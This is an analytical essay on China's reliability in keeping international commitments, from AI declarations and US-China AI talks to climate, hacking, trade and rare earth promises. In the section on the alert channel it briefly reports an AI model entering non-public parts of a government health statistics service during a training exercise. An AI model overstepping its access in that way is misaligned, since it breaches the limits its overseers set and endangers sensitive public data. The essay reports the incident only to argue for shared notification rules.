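China accepted seven of the eleven texts and the United States eight. All three American refusals came after Trump returned to office, whereas China refused texts both before and after his return. Three of China's four refusals concerned military AI. On that subject, the United States wrote one declaration, endorsed the next and stayed out of the last. China was more consistent, declining every text after it joined the first call in The Hague, but that consistency did not help countries that wanted limits on military AI.

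China has not endorsed the American political declaration on keeping military AI accountable and in line with the laws of war, though 55 countries have. According to Camp and Bachman, Chinese delegates gave no public explanation for staying out and said only that major powers should take a "prudent and responsible attitude". Camp and Bachman suspect that China did not want to restrict its military options. China may also have disliked joining a text written in Washington, but that can't explain why it refused to endorse the September 2024 text, which South Korea and its co-hosts took the lead in drafting.

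The one civilian text that China declined to sign was more specific than the ones it signed. In that text, from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ministers said they would work towards shared thresholds for when a model's risks become severe. China attended the meeting but did not sign. A single case is too little to establish a pattern, but it fits China's preference for statements of principle.

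Some gaps in China's record do not reflect a refusal. Camp and Bachman note that the United States did much of its work on international AI rules through the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. But China could have adopted the OECD's AI principles, as several non-members have, and it did not.

China has been most supportive at the UN. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, and China backed both. This matches what it had been asking for since 2023, which shows a consistent position. But it is weak evidence of reliability, because the panel summarises research, the dialogue lets governments talk, and neither can force China to act against its wishes.

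### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Talks with Washington are a better test because they deal with the two countries' own systems. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, and both followed through six months later, when officials met in Geneva.

The two sides seem to have taken the meeting seriously. The United States sent officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from five ministries and agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, as well as from the office that runs the party's foreign affairs commission. But the summaries that each government published afterwards had little in common. As Camp and Bachman point out, the Americans raised China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressures", probably meaning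 export controls. China also wanted the UN to lead on global AI rules, but the American summary didn't mention the UN.

The Geneva channel then lapsed without either side announcing its end. Trump's return to office explains only part of the gap, because the two governments held no second round during the eight months Biden remained president after Geneva. In April 2025, Camp and Bachman found that the Trump administration had still not said whether it wanted to continue the talks.

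Disagreement over the agenda is probably one reason the AI talks lapsed. After Geneva, each side could reasonably doubt that another meeting would help. China also suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it might have held back on AI talks for the same reason. But Xi still discussed AI risks with Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in late August. There is too little public evidence to say which government let the AI talks lapse.

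Despite the lapse, Biden and Xi reached their most concrete AI agreement, the statement on human control of nuclear weapons, at their last meeting, in Peru in November 2024. The United States had already accepted the principle in a 2022 joint document with Britain and France, and its officials had been urging China to do the same. China's agreement was therefore new. Camp and Bachman take it as a sign that China's positions on military AI "may have red lines", even though it had refused the broader declaration a year earlier.

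China and the United States both included the principle in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can later deny having accepted it. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either government could still follow its wording while using an AI system to sort satellite images, warn of an incoming attack and recommend a response. An officer with a few minutes to decide could then approve the recommendation without being able to check it.

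### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They did not establish the AI dialogue until the Washington meeting, about 28 months after the Geneva talks.

Trade officials prepared the new AI talks. The weekend before the summit, Bessent and his Chinese counterparts discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The headline omits "under the trade mechanism", which makes it sound as if the 2024 talks in Geneva never happened. Diplomats and security staff led the 2024 talks, but the new ones grew out of bargaining over tariffs and rare earths, so a collapse of the trade truce could easily end the AI dialogue too.

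The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the AI passages from both, which differ in small ways.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
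| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alert channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The different names matter because the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China did not use the term the next day, or in its main statements on the dialogue since. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, it appears only where Trump is speaking. Either Xi never agreed to the term or his government ignored the agreement within hours. The first seems much more likely, and it is a reason for caution when American officials announce what Xi has accepted.

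Wang Yi told reporters that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). His ministry's list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), does not include that pledge. American officials had accused China of "misuse" of AI after the Geneva talks, so the two governments might endorse the pledge with different offenders in mind.

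The ministry's list is more specific about trade than about AI. It includes tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods, while the AI item offers an exchange of views and a channel. The AI item would also be far harder to verify than the next one on the list, the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the Chinese statement "light on details".

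The two governments also want different outcomes from the dialogue. In October, Wang said that they should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Stan quotes Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as insisting that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If years of talks produce no rules, Kratsios could call that a success, and Wang could blame the Americans for the lack of rules.

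### What did Xi agree to in Shenzhen?

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. His description of the agreement varied in the remarks AsiaOne quoted. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

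Requiring human involvement in "any" decision is much stricter than requiring it only in "major" operations. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The stricter rule would bar an AI system from running such a gun by itself. A rule covering only major operations would allow it, and would also allow a drone to choose its own targets during an attack that a general had approved. The word "involved" is also as vague as "human control" in China's weapons papers.

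What Xi agreed to is harder to find. Xinhua's report of the meeting, which Guangming Online published as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention weapons, armies or military decisions. Wang had used almost the same words in October.

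Xinhua reported that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It presented the remark about AI as something Xi said the countries *should* do, in the same part of the report as his demands on Taiwan. This distinction is important because an agreed outcome in a diplomatic readout commits both governments, while a leader's remark shows only what he wanted.

Small differences in English wording matter less than the omission of an entire agreement on military AI, which no translator would remove. In the copy of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) on the Chinese government's website, Xi describes a "new positioning" for the relationship, while Guangming Online's copy, published the next day, has "new vision". A translator probably changed the phrase to polish the text.

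The gap has several possible explanations. Xi may have agreed privately but preferred not to say so in public, perhaps because his generals had not approved a text. He may have repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent understood it, or chose to present it, as a promise about armies. Or Trump may have proposed the idea and Xi did not object. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

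If China fielded a drone swarm in 2028 that picked its own targets, an American official could accuse Xi of breaking his word in Shenzhen. China could cite its readout from the time and reply that Xi had made no such promise. It could also say that the swarm was under human control because an officer could call it back, which is how China has described "acceptable" autonomous weapons since 2022. A later American administration could use the same vagueness and easily say that Bessent's remarks, made in a television interview, did not bind it. The 2024 nuclear statement is stronger on this point because both governments published the same principle.

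### Do the November round and the alert channel exist?

The only dated promise in the September agreement was to hold another exchange in November. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange, and China's public summary had not listed model testing as a topic, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

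Neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions such a round. It may still have taken place, because officials can meet without publicity and leaders' readouts often leave out lower-level talks. Neither government had said who would attend the promised "exchange", how long it would last or whether it would publish anything, so a few minutes on AI between Trump and Xi on 19 November might qualify. Both governments could then claim to have met the one deadline they set, even if their experts did not meet that month.

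The governments have agreed to create the alert channel, but in November Bessent still described it as something they were establishing. According to EconoTimes, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what should happen afterward. The United States had earlier proposed a system only for incidents that threaten national security, but the agreed text does not include that limit.

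OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. It found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report before Chinese engineers noticed the intrusion and took it for espionage. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of mistake in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, arguing that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common idea of how to respond.

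A working channel could outlast the people who created it, unlike a friendship between presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The planned agreement on crisis communication between the two militaries is part of the same effort. In September the governments promised to conclude it "as soon as possible" rather than by a set date.

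### Which promises can outsiders check?

A promise is evidence of a government's reliability only if outsiders would probably notice a breach. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is reliable. A reliable government never breaks a promise, and an unreliable one has a 50% chance of breaking this one. Seeing no breach for several years should raise the observer's estimate to 67% if outsiders would notice every breach, but to only 51% if they would notice one in ten.

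The nuclear statement is close to the second case, because outsiders cannot inspect either country's command systems. China may be keeping its promise fully, but its partners can learn almost nothing about its reliability from the lack of detected violations, and Beijing can learn just as little about Washington's.

The Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations are public, but they require so little that it is hard to say what would breach them. A government that had signed all three and done nothing else about AI safety would still be in compliance.

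It is easy to check whether promised meetings took place, and China and the United States have the same mixed record on them. The two governments held the Geneva talks they had promised, let them lapse, and agreed to start again more than two years later. Because a dialogue needs both sides, its failure rarely shows which one was unreliable. Xi's leadership of China throughout that time did not prevent the first talks from lapsing.

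Xi's July 2026 pledges of training places and weather-warning systems are the easiest of China's AI promises to check, but they are not part of these negotiations. China wanted to give this aid, so delivering it is an easier test than holding back a weapon or reporting an embarrassing accident.

The two governments could make more useful commitments without being intrusive. They could name the offices that run the alert channel, test it on a fixed schedule and publish the dates. They could also settle the military question by publishing one sentence in both languages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could slow even that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

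## China's record on promises in climate, cyber, arms control and trade

China's AI promises are too recent, and mostly too vague, to show whether it keeps its word when doing so hurts its interests. Its promises in other fields are older, and some date back more than ten years. Xi was in power when China made each promise below and when it kept or broke it, so a change of leader in Beijing cannot explain any change in its conduct.

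### Staying in Paris, suspending the talks

Climate policy offers the best evidence that China is the steadier partner. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own targets for limiting emissions and reports on its progress. China and the United States formally joined on the same day in September 2016. China has stayed in since then, while the United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time because a new president had reversed his predecessor's decision.

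It has had mixed success with its own targets.

| What China promised | Latest position |
|---|---|
| 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 | Reached in mid-2024; more than 1,800 by the end of 2025 |
| About 25% of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | About 20% in 2024 |
| Carbon dioxide per unit of economic output more than 65% below 2005 by 2030 | About 52% below in 2024 |
| A peak in carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 | Emissions roughly flat in 2024 and 2025 |
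| "Strict control" of new coal power through 2025 | Approvals of more than 100 gigawatts in both 2022 and 2023 |

China is furthest behind on emissions per unit of output. By its own annual figures, these fell only about 8% from 2020 to 2024, although its five-year plan called for an 18% cut by 2025. To reach the 2030 target, they would have to fall about 5% a year from 2024, compared with 2% a year over the previous four years. China probably came close to the 5% pace in 2025, when its economy grew by about 5% and its total emissions hardly changed.

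Xi made the coal promise himself, at Biden's climate summit in April 2021. That autumn much of China ran short of electricity, and officials began approving coal plants faster than they had in years. They said the country needed a secure supply and a backup for wind and solar. Within a year of Xi's promise, Chinese policy no longer matched it. The approvals do not prove that China will miss its climate targets, because new plants that run only occasionally may add little to emissions.

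China has had to give up little to stay in the Paris Agreement. It makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, wants to import less oil, and chose targets it expected to meet. Its membership shows that Beijing does not drop a policy merely because Washington has, which is valuable to partners. But staying in the agreement does not show that Beijing would keep a promise once that promise conflicted with China's interests.

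Climate talks with Washington were less secure. In Glasgow in November 2021, the two governments agreed to set up a working group on cutting emissions during the 2020s. In August 2022, US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation in five other fields, including climate. This is *issue linkage*, in which a government suspends or grants cooperation in one field because of a dispute or bargain in another.

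Beijing had warned that it might suspend climate talks. In September 2021 Wang Yi told John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. After the suspension, Kerry said China was punishing the whole world, and poor countries most of all. Formal talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, but the Glasgow working group did not start work until a year later. China kept its domestic climate targets throughout.

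### The pledge against commercial hacking

In Washington in September 2015, Xi and Obama each promised that his government would not steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The pledge still allowed spying for national security. Xi had good reason to agree, because Obama's officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking.

In June 2016 the security firm FireEye examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, and found that break-ins had become far less frequent than three years earlier. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By then the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and Xi was reorganising the army and disciplining officers who used its resources for private gain. The pledge may have reinforced a change that was already under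 way.

The hacking also seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and its contractors. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China still engaged in cyber theft of trade secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers, alleging that they worked with the ministry's Tianjin bureau and broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. In July 2021 prosecutors charged three ministry officers over thefts that had continued until 2018.

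It is hard to tell how much of the decline was real, because the ministry's hackers were more careful than the army's. To use invented numbers, suppose investigators detect 60% of break-ins by careless hackers and 20% of those by careful ones. If careful hackers replaced careless ones while break-ins stayed at 100 a year, the recorded total would drop from 60 to 20. If the charges prosecutors brought in 2018 and 2021 are correct, some commercial theft continued, but neither the charges nor FireEye's count can show whether China stole less overall.

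China denies hacking for commercial gain and describes itself as a leading victim of American hacking. It can point to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's networks. The US government replies that it does not pass what it steals to American companies. That distinction fits a country with private arms makers better than one with state-owned arms makers. Chinese spies who steal a jet engine design may be serving both the air force and a state company, and the pledge covers only theft *intended* to help companies.

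The Chinese operations that have most alarmed Washington in recent years do not clearly breach Xi Jinping's 2015 pledge, which covered only theft for commercial gain. Chinese hackers have broken into American power, water and telephone networks, apparently to gather intelligence or prepare for wartime sabotage. Xi never promised to refrain from either. The pledge would prohibit state hackers from stealing an advanced AI model so that a Chinese company could sell it, but not from stealing the same model for the army.

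### Statements of intention on the Spratlys and Taiwan

During the same visit in September 2015, Xi stood beside Obama and said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands. China was building artificial islands there, on reefs in the South China Sea that several of its neighbours also claim. By late 2016, satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven artificial islands. By 2018, according to American officials, China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest.

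American officials and many Asian governments took Xi's words as a promise and accused him of breaking it. In China's interpretation, he stated an intention and never defined "militarization". The foreign ministry had said months earlier that the islands would serve "necessary" military defence as well as civilian purposes, so a close observer would have expected some weapons. Chinese officials also blame the weapons on the American warships that began sailing near the islands in October 2015. The defence ministry compared its guns to a slingshot that someone prepares when threatened at their own door.

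The Chinese reading is defensible for guns that protect a runway, but much less so for missiles that can sink ships hundreds of kilometres away. The American patrols do not excuse the missiles, since the United States had never agreed to stay away. But Xi's statement was vague enough that Beijing has never had to admit breaking it. An AI commitment phrased as an intention would give both governments the same latitude.

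Washington has relied on similar wording. In a joint communiqué with China in August 1982, the Reagan administration said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Sales have continued under every president since. Beijing calls this a broken promise, while Washington says the reduction always depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement.

In 2024 China stopped nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials from the two countries had held arms control consultations in Washington in November 2023, and the United States wanted another round, but on 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that China would "hold off". According to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024), the Biden administration had approved four arms packages worth a little over $1 billion since the November meeting, though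 approvals do not always lead to deliveries. Congress had also set aside $2 billion to finance arms for Taiwan.

Lin told reporters that the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the United States was fully responsible, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The State Department answered that linking the arms sales to the nuclear talks raised the risk of an arms race. China had not promised a second round of talks, so it broke no commitment. But it had not announced its decision, and Lin spoke only after American officials had told the press that China had declined a follow-up meeting, according to Wang's *Arms control consultations with US halted* (2024).

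Taiwan may not have been the only reason. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, argues in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024) that Beijing had already found the talks disappointing. The Americans wanted to know more about China's growing arsenal, while the Chinese wanted Washington to give up "strategic competition". By the time of an unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024, a Chinese veteran of such dialogues had "lost heart" in them. If Kulacki is right, Beijing gave up little by suspending the consultations, and the arms sales let it blame Washington. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Beijing is sacrificing useful talks over Taiwan or using Taiwan as an excuse to leave talks it dislikes.

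The suspension did not spread to everything nuclear. Four months later, Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

### Phase One: $502 billion promised, $289 billion bought

The trade agreement that Trump and China's vice premier, Liu He, signed in January 2020 is the easiest of these promises to check because it set dollar amounts. In this Phase One deal, China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion. *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022) found that China bought $288.8 billion, or 57% of that total, which was $13.6 billion less than it would have bought at 2017 levels.

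| Category | Share of the commitment China bought | What held purchases back |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% | Soybeans recovered but missed their target |
| Manufactured goods | 59% | Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded; carmakers had moved production out of the United States |
| Services | 52% | The pandemic stopped most travel |
| Energy | 37% | The target was more than American exporters could supply |

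The State Council Information Office's *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says that China "scrupulously honored" the deal. It blames the shortfall on the pandemic, congestion in American ports, Boeing's production problems and American beef that cost about 50% more than South American beef. It also notes that Chinese imports from the United States rose by 10.1% in 2020 and 31.9% in 2021.

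Several of these excuses are sound. Bown agrees that the pandemic ruined any chance of success, and he says American energy companies warned in January 2020 that they could not supply what Trump had agreed to sell on their behalf. He thinks both sides showed some bad faith in signing such unrealistic targets. Both governments also left most of their trade-war tariffs in place, which made American goods more expensive for private Chinese buyers.

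Other parts of the defence are weaker. The growth figures start from 2019, when the trade war had already depressed trade, while the deal measured purchases against 2017. The Chinese officials also complain of American controls on semiconductors, but their main example dates from October 2022, ten months after the purchasing period ended. Earlier American restrictions may even have helped China towards its target, because Chinese companies threatened with them stocked up on chips. The pandemic cannot explain why China failed to use the deal's procedure for unforeseen disasters, which the State Council officials say it chose not to invoke out of goodwill. China would have a better claim to reliability if it had asked in 2020 for the targets to be lowered, instead of missing them and later saying it had honoured the agreement.

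In 2020, while Trump was still in office, China bought only 59% of what it had committed to buy that year, so the change of American president does not explain the shortfall.

China did better on promises that its regulators could carry out themselves. It amended its patent law, reopened its market to American beef and poultry, and let American banks own Chinese securities firms outright. Bown considered these parts of the deal worth keeping. The Congressional Research Service is more sceptical and notes that negotiators left the hardest issues, such as industrial subsidies, for later talks that never produced a second deal.

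The dispute is still open. In October 2025, the US Trade Representative's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* announced an investigation into China's "apparent failure to comply" with the deal. The investigation could lead to new tariffs. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, replied that China had fulfilled the deal and that American export controls had violated its spirit.

China has done better with a narrower promise since then. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the White House said that China would buy 12 million tons of soybeans by the end of the year. Bessent later gave the deadline as the end of February 2026. Traders said in January that China had bought that amount, according to Country Guide's *China hits 12 million ton U.S. soybean target pledged in trade truce*. By November, China was close to the 25 million tons due for 2026. But *China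 Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that a further $17 billion of farm purchases looked unlikely, and that Beijing had never formally confirmed that promise after the White House announced it in May. As with military AI in Shenzhen, one government announced a commitment that the other did not publish.

### Rare earths on short notice

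China mines and refines most of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but each soon accused the other of breaking it. Washington said that China was issuing licences too slowly. Beijing objected to new American restrictions, including the warning about Huawei's AI chips that the Commerce Department issued a day after the truce.

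The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2025) announced that exporters anywhere in the world would need its approval to ship certain goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. The rule covered parts for semiconductors and AI equipment made outside China. Beijing cited national security and complained that Washington had kept adding restrictions during negotiations.

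The October rule alarmed governments outside the dispute. A Dutch or Korean company that made chip equipment could have needed a Chinese licence to sell it to a third country. China was copying an American method, since the United States had long applied its own chip controls to foreign-made goods.

After Busan, China suspended the October rule from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). The United States suspended its blacklist extension. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that China left in place its April licensing requirements and its ban on selling dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the American military. Beijing therefore kept its promise to suspend the October rule but still controlled how much of these metals it shipped.

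In September 2026 an American official told the *Financial Times* that China had delivered only two thirds of the rare earths it had promised, according to *美官員嚴詞施壓北京落實釜山協議* (曾, 2026), on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Neither government has published the promised volumes, so outsiders cannot check the official's figure. On 6 November Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told China's vice premier that China must meet its commitments immediately, as AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports. China said that further farm purchases depended on tariff cuts the two sides had agreed in September. Greer said that the United States was about halfway through its share of those cuts and that China had not finished its own.

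On 9 November, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, a day before it was due to end (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Greer said that the governments had earlier agreed to two six-month extensions, but settled on two months because of American doubts about Chinese compliance (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026). Two weeks later, China also extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms makers use, four days before that suspension was due to end. A Chinese trade researcher described this extension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

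A buyer could fairly see it differently. A company that needs rare earths to equip a data centre in 2028 had a one-year guarantee in November 2025 but only a two-month guarantee a year later, even though the same two leaders were in office on both dates.

### What a quarrel interrupts

These cases have something in common. When a dispute with Washington intruded, China usually suspended joint work and left its domestic policies alone.

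| Trigger | What China suspended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US charges against five army officers, May 2014 | A joint working group on cyber security | Ministers began a new dialogue after 19 months |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Climate talks | Resumed after 3 months |
| The same visit | Military talks and cooperation against drug trafficking | Leaders agreed to resume them after 15 months |
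| Arms sales to Taiwan, confirmed July 2024 | Nuclear arms control consultations | No new round before Biden left office |

Drug policy is the clearest example of China keeping its own rules while suspending cooperation with the United States. In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control all variants of fentanyl, the opioid behind most American overdose deaths, and it did so in May 2019. China stopped working with American drug investigators after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but it kept the controls. Chinese rules requiring companies to test their AI models should likewise survive a crisis over Taiwan. The US-China AI dialogue and its planned alert channel are the kind of cooperation China has suspended before, and the channel would be needed most during such a crisis.

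China seldom breaks a promise by suspending a dialogue, because it has rarely promised to protect one from other disputes. But suspensions make it a less useful partner. Foreign governments can often predict what will provoke Beijing, since it says openly that Taiwan comes first, but they can't predict when a provocation will occur. In August 2022, China stopped eight kinds of cooperation on a single day. A leader who controls every ministry can do that more easily than one who must persuade a legislature and rival departments. The concentration of power that makes Xi's policies look steady may therefore also make cooperation with him easier to interrupt.

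The United States uses issue linkage too. In February 2023 Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon had drifted over American territory, and in 2025 Trump traded chip controls for rare earths. China also uses linkage against countries other than the United States. It has had a free trade agreement with Australia in force since 2015, but in 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put duties of about 80% on Australian barley. In March 2021 it set duties of up to 218% on Australian wine. Beijing said that Australian producers were selling below cost. It dropped the duties in 2023 and 2024, after Australians elected a different government. McGillivray and Smith's theory predicts this kind of recovery after a change of leader, although in this case the punished country changed its government and had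 broken no agreement.

These cases do not show how often China keeps its promises. People remember them because most ended in a public quarrel, while promises kept quietly attract little attention. Most also involve the United States, China's main rival, so they may be a poor guide to how Beijing would treat Brazil or Kenya. Several are ambiguous because the promise was vague or the other side had also failed to deliver. Cross-national studies of alliances do not rely on hand-picked cases, but they cover only changes of leader.

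China does not automatically let a dispute in one area block cooperation in another. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Xi still met Trump and talked about coordinating on AI risks. Greer said that China had raised Taiwan, as it usually does, but had not tied it to rare earths. He added that some retaliation for the chip rule would not be unusual.

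## How AI policy and its officials change inside China

Since 2017 the Chinese government has loosened and tightened its control of AI several times, all under Xi. The agencies in charge and many of the officials have also changed. Foreign partners mainly need to know whether these domestic changes affect what China promises abroad.

### Four periods under one leader

Singer and Sheehan, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

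| Period | Approach | Leading agency | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Heavy investment, few rules | Science ministry | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms | Cyberspace Administration | Level with the United States, or ahead in places | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 |
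| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Looser rules to help companies catch up | Cyberspace Administration and planning commission | Behind | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment |
| Since early 2025 | Faster adoption, with some new controls | Unclear | Level again | Weak |

In the first period, Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI companies rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Provinces competed to become AI centres, and regulators rarely intervened.

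The crackdown began in 2020, when regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute. They later fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. The Cyberspace Administration then wrote rules for the algorithms that choose what people see online. One requirement, that companies spread "positive energy", was too vague to enforce.

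Policy changed again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and showed how far Chinese companies had fallen behind in generative AI. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration still proposed strict rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and their models' answers were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were much softer. Companies and experts can therefore change Chinese policy, much as Nvidia's chief executive changed American policy on chips.

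The return to growth had begun more than two years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 restored Chinese leaders' confidence, and signs of tighter control soon followed. Provincial officials began screening DeepSeek's investors, some of its employees reportedly handed in their passports, and the authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. But the government also wanted faster adoption. Through its "AI Plus" campaign, it urges every industry to use AI, and the planning commission intends to deepen the campaign through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

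Singer and Sheehan think these swings follow a pattern in which Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. If so, a partner could often predict the direction of the next change despite China's secrecy. But the pattern is based on only three completed periods. They also argue that economic strength and technological confidence rose and fell together until 2025, which fits the first period poorly, because the economy was growing steadily while China was still catching up in AI. Now that Chinese AI is strong and the economy is weak, they find it "harder than ever" to anticipate what Beijing will do.

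Most of these swings affected China's own companies and users. China's two main demands of other countries, equal access and fewer technology controls, stayed the same from 2021 to 2026. This weakens the objection that hidden policy shifts make China an inconsistent partner. The travel restrictions are an exception, because scientists who cannot visit each other's laboratories will find it harder to agree on how to test a dangerous model.

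### The AI law

China's government can keep an aim for years without acting on it, as it did with a general AI law. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, both times among the bills that ministries were still preparing. In 2025 it dropped the bill and promised only to work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

The State Council's plan for 2026 promises in its preface to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but none of the 42 draft laws it lists is an AI law. The list has 14 drafts to send to the legislature and 28 more in preparation, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*.

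Officials kept mentioning one all year:

- In March Zhao Leji, who heads the legislature's standing committee, promised more *research* on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026).
- In April a legislative official described a tailored approach that MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) found largely continuous with earlier thinking.
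- In the summer the planning commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, wanted to speed up the law itself, as Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports. He linked AI governance to the effects of AI on jobs and incomes.
- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another planning commission official, promised to accelerate a "basic, comprehensive" law, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026), which noted that the country still had no national law devoted to AI.

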